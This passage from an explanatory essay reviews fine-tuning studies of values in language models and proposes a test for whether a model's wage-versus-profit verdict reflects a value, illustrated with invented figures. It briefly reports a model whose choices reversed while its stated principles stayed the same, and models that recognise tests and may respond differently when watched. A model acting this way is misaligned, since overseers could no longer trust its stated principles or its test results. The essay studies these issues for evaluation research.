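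All the models then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew, so those examples couldn't show which motive a model had. But the researchers also tested a 110-billion-parameter model on assignments where the two pointed to different crews. The version trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

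The charter motive was fragile. When the team replaced 2% of the training assignments with assignments that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Because the team knew exactly what had changed between the two versions, this is unusually direct evidence that a model's choices can reverse while its stated principles stay the same.

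Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. As the extra cost rose, the original charter model kept choosing the charter's crew, while the version with the 2% of conflicting examples chose it less and less often. A tester could similarly vary the cost for pay and profits, since how much profit a model will give up for the cleaners is more informative than whether it prefers them when doing so costs nothing.

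Most conditions had only one training run, and the invented world is much simpler than a real workplace.

### Training in one value and watching the others

If a value is a standing tendency, strengthening it should change a model's behaviour on tasks it wasn't trained on. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained 15 values, one at a time, into eight open models. They used a language model to label the values expressed in existing pairs of answers, kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value, and trained each model to prefer that answer.

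The effect was measured by how often the target value appeared when the models wrote about 212 political topics. In base models, training alone raised this rate from under 2% of responses to between 5% and 11%. In post-trained models, it rose only from about 3% to about 4%. Telling the post-trained models to express the value raised the rate to 16–54%, and combining the instruction with training raised it the most.

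Training on one value also made related values appear more often, such as innovation after training on creativity and fairness after training on justice. This is weak evidence of a value, because these words often occur together in text. More interestingly, models trained on empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more harmful requests, while models trained on creativity refused fewer. Training on any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and more validating of the user. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, so the training hadn't simply damaged the models.

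However, Arora and colleagues left the instruction in the prompt when they measured refusals and empathetic language. A model told to express empathy may well write differently regardless of its training, so these results can't show how much of the change came from training.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, avoided this problem by training 49 values into four base models and testing them on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They measured the effect on 66 values. If a model acts on a value in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is

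*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the share rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

For example, if training a model to be empathetic raised its honest choices from 60% to 70%, *G* would be 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

The team then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost no help, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it acted on each value was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. A tester therefore can't rely on the dictionary definition of "fairness" to predict which choices it will affect in a model. Comparing the text of example answers also worked much better than comparing descriptions, so some of these effects may still follow similarities in wording.

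### When a change spreads for the wrong reason

A change that spreads to other subjects doesn't always reflect a value. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written from either a right-leaning or left-leaning position. The answers were measured and factually defensible, and never mentioned parties or politicians. The models' opinions moved in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes. Their answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

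That shift looks like a general political outlook, but part of the change probably comes from associations between words. Graham and colleagues also asked the models about literal directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose options like right, clockwise and starboard 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics did so 54–55% of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics 39–42%. Views on taxation give no reason to prefer one of these directions over another. The team leaves the cause of the wider shift open. A test of values therefore needs tasks where word associations would predict either no particular answer or the wrong one.

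A fine-tuning test also needs a second model trained in the opposite direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) trained one copy of a model to like sports teams from the American South and another to like teams from coastal states. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 almost every time. The southern copy sometimes rated it at 1, which would have looked like learned conservatism if Terry had trained only that copy. But the coastal copy sometimes did the same, and the two copies' political answers were generally similar. Some of their explanations were nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection", so the training may mostly have made the models less coherent.

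With controls like these, an intervention is better evidence than a correlation such as the one Ceron and colleagues found between models' opinions and their training text. If researchers train two copies of a model in the same way except for the examples, any reliable difference between the copies must come from the examples.

The result from the copies shows that a value can be trained into a model and what else changes with it, but not whether the released model already had that value or where its verdicts came from. Later training can also remove the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in similar situations, but that the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason.

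### A complete test for one claim

A tester has to combine several kinds of evidence to find out whether a released model's verdict on pay and profits comes from a value, a factual belief, a text pattern, a trained persona or policy, or the test itself.

The tester can start with facts about wages that do have an answer key, choosing them so that truth and political usefulness vary separately.

| | Helps campaigners for a higher minimum wage | Helps their opponents |
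|---|---|---|
| True | The US federal minimum wage bought less in 2009 than in 1968. | Most US workers paid by the hour earn more than the federal minimum wage. |
| False | The US federal minimum wage has not changed since 1985. | The US federal minimum wage rises automatically with prices every year. |

With many statements of each kind, the tester can calculate two effects from how often the model answers "true":

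truth effect = average for true statements − average for false statements

side effect = average for statements that help campaigners − average for statements that help opponents

A model that judges these facts on the evidence should have a large truth effect and a side effect near zero. A large side effect would mean its factual verdicts partly follow political agreement. The tester can also calculate both effects for a probe's scores.

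The next step is to reword and negate the value claim, correcting for the model's tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given. Some rewordings should also swap the two sides' vocabulary. For example, "Compensation growth in the bottom wage decile should take priority over shareholder returns" favours pay in the language of an investors' report, while "Hard-working families who own a shop deserve to keep what they earn before staff get a rise" favours profits in the language of a campaign leaflet.

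As a baseline, the tester can train a simple program to guess which side a statement takes from sequences of one to three words. The program should do well on ordinary statements and badly on the swapped ones. If the language model makes the same mistakes as this program, there is little reason to think its judgements reflect more than word patterns.

The tester then repeats the claim while the model plays characters with no obvious stake in it, such as a translator or a chemistry teacher. The tester should also repeat the factual statements, because a character can change a model's opinions without changing most of its knowledge. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), a chatbot designed to lean left correctly judged 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones. For one designed to lean right, the figures were 80–86%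 for true headlines and 85–91% for false ones.

The most important part of the test is a pay budget, presented as a plain spreadsheet, in which the model chooses between a rise for the cleaners and an equally expensive one for the managers. The tester should also include a shift rota and a training budget, because the model's preferences may change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences between countries shift substantially with the kind of work they are doing, such as writing a news article or a video script.

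Some versions should also change the facts. In one, better pay wouldn't reduce staff turnover. In another, a pay rise would lead the owner to replace the cleaners with a contractor.

Finally, the tester can steer the model by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. That direction should come from claims about other subjects, such as rents and bank charges, so that it isn't specific to the wording about wages. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "general political neurons", individual units of the network whose activity changes with political training on every topic, and neurons that matter for only one topic. The tester should then compare how a small push away from the worst-off changes the verdict and the budget, using equally large pushes in random directions as a control.

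### Two models with the same verdict

Suppose two models both call the claim true 90% of the time. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the claim true | 90% | 90% |
| Calls its negation true | 10% | 20% |
| Truth effect for facts about wages | 87 points | 58 points |
| Side effect for facts about wages | 2 points | 28 points |
| Puts pay first when the vocabulary is swapped (word counter: 22%) | 86% | 34% |
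| Calls the claim true while playing neutral characters | 84% | 68% |
| Favours the cleaners in the pay budget | 78% | 53% |
| Favours the cleaners when pay doesn't affect turnover | 75% | 52% |
| Advises a rise that would cost the cleaners their jobs | 18% | 81% |
| Fall in agreement with the claim after steering | 31 points | 38 points |
| Fall in budget choices favouring the cleaners after steering | 20 points | 2 points |

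Both models usually reject the claim's negation, so neither verdict comes from agreeing with everything. After correcting for acquiescence, their endorsement is nearly the same, at 0.40 and 0.35.

Model B's other results fit a text pattern. Its verdicts mostly follow the vocabulary when vocabulary and meaning conflict, and it accepts many falsehoods that help campaigners. It recommends a pay rise even when the rise would put the cleaners out of work. In the budget, which contains nothing that sounds like a political argument, it has almost no preference. Steering changes its verdict a great deal but doesn't affect the budget. A trained policy of siding with the low-paid on political questions would explain some of this, but swapping the vocabulary should then have had less effect, since the statements were still recognisably about pay and profits.

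Model A looks much more like a model with a value. It favours the cleaners in a task that doesn't mention fairness, and changes its advice when a rise would harm them. A belief that better pay reduces turnover can't explain its choices, because they hardly change when that benefit is absent. Some other factual belief might still explain them, such as that managers' rises are usually wasted, and the tester would have to rule out each plausible one separately. The value may also belong to the Assistant character rather than the network, since a model playing a chemistry teacher could keep most of that character.

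If a third model favoured the cleaners in every budget but answered "it depends" to the claim itself, it would probably have a value that it doesn't state because it was trained to be politically balanced.

### Why the results can't simply be multiplied

Treating every result in the table as a separate piece of evidence can overstate the case for a value. Suppose Model A favours the cleaners in the pay budget, the rota and the training budget. If a model with the value would do so with probability 0.8 each time, and a model with only a text pattern with probability 0.2, each result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the three ratios gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise the probability of a value from 50% to over 98%.

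That calculation assumes that a text-pattern model's results are independent of one another. But some text patterns may be broad enough to cover all three tasks, for instance if the training text includes many management guides that recommend looking after junior staff. Say that 10% of text-pattern models have learned such a broad pattern and pass each task with probability 0.8, while the other 90% pass with probability 0.133. The average is still 0.2, so any single task looks exactly as informative as before. But the probability that a text-pattern model passes all three is

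0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.133³ ≈ 0.053,

compared with 0.8³ = 0.512 for a model with the value. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9.6 instead of 64, and the probability of a value rises to about 91%.

More tasks of the same kind would hardly help. With these numbers, the ratio can never exceed 10, because a model with the broad pattern is as likely to pass each budget task as a model with the value. The tester would learn more from one case where the advice in management guides conflicts with the cleaners' interests.

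Other rows of the table overlap too. The steering direction comes from verdicts, so whatever distorts the verdicts may distort the direction. The ordinary budget and the turnover version share most of their wording. Agreeing with the claim and rejecting its negation may both come from one memorised opinion.

### What the test can't settle

Companies don't let outsiders read or change the activations of most leading models, so the steering rows would be blank for them. Graham and colleagues could train GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid service and read its answers, but they couldn't see what the training had changed inside. The case that a closed model holds a value would have to rely on behaviour alone. Behavioural evidence might satisfy an interpretationist, but the broad text pattern would be harder to rule out.

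A model may also recognise the test. Song and colleagues found that models could often tell what a questionnaire item was meant to measure, and a spreadsheet with a row for cleaners and a row for managers is also fairly obvious. The tester could make the decision a small part of a longer job, such as preparing a whole year's accounts, and compare the results with those from the obvious version. If the preference for the cleaners shrinks in the longer job, part of it was probably a response to the test. If it stays the same, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

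The lack of an answer key for value claims is harder to work around. The facts about wages show whether a model can separate truth from political usefulness, but not how much pay ought to count against profits. The tester also has to decide which choices express concern for the cleaners. Model A gets credit in the table for advising against a rise that would cost them their jobs, but a union organiser might reply that giving in to such threats keeps cleaners' pay low.
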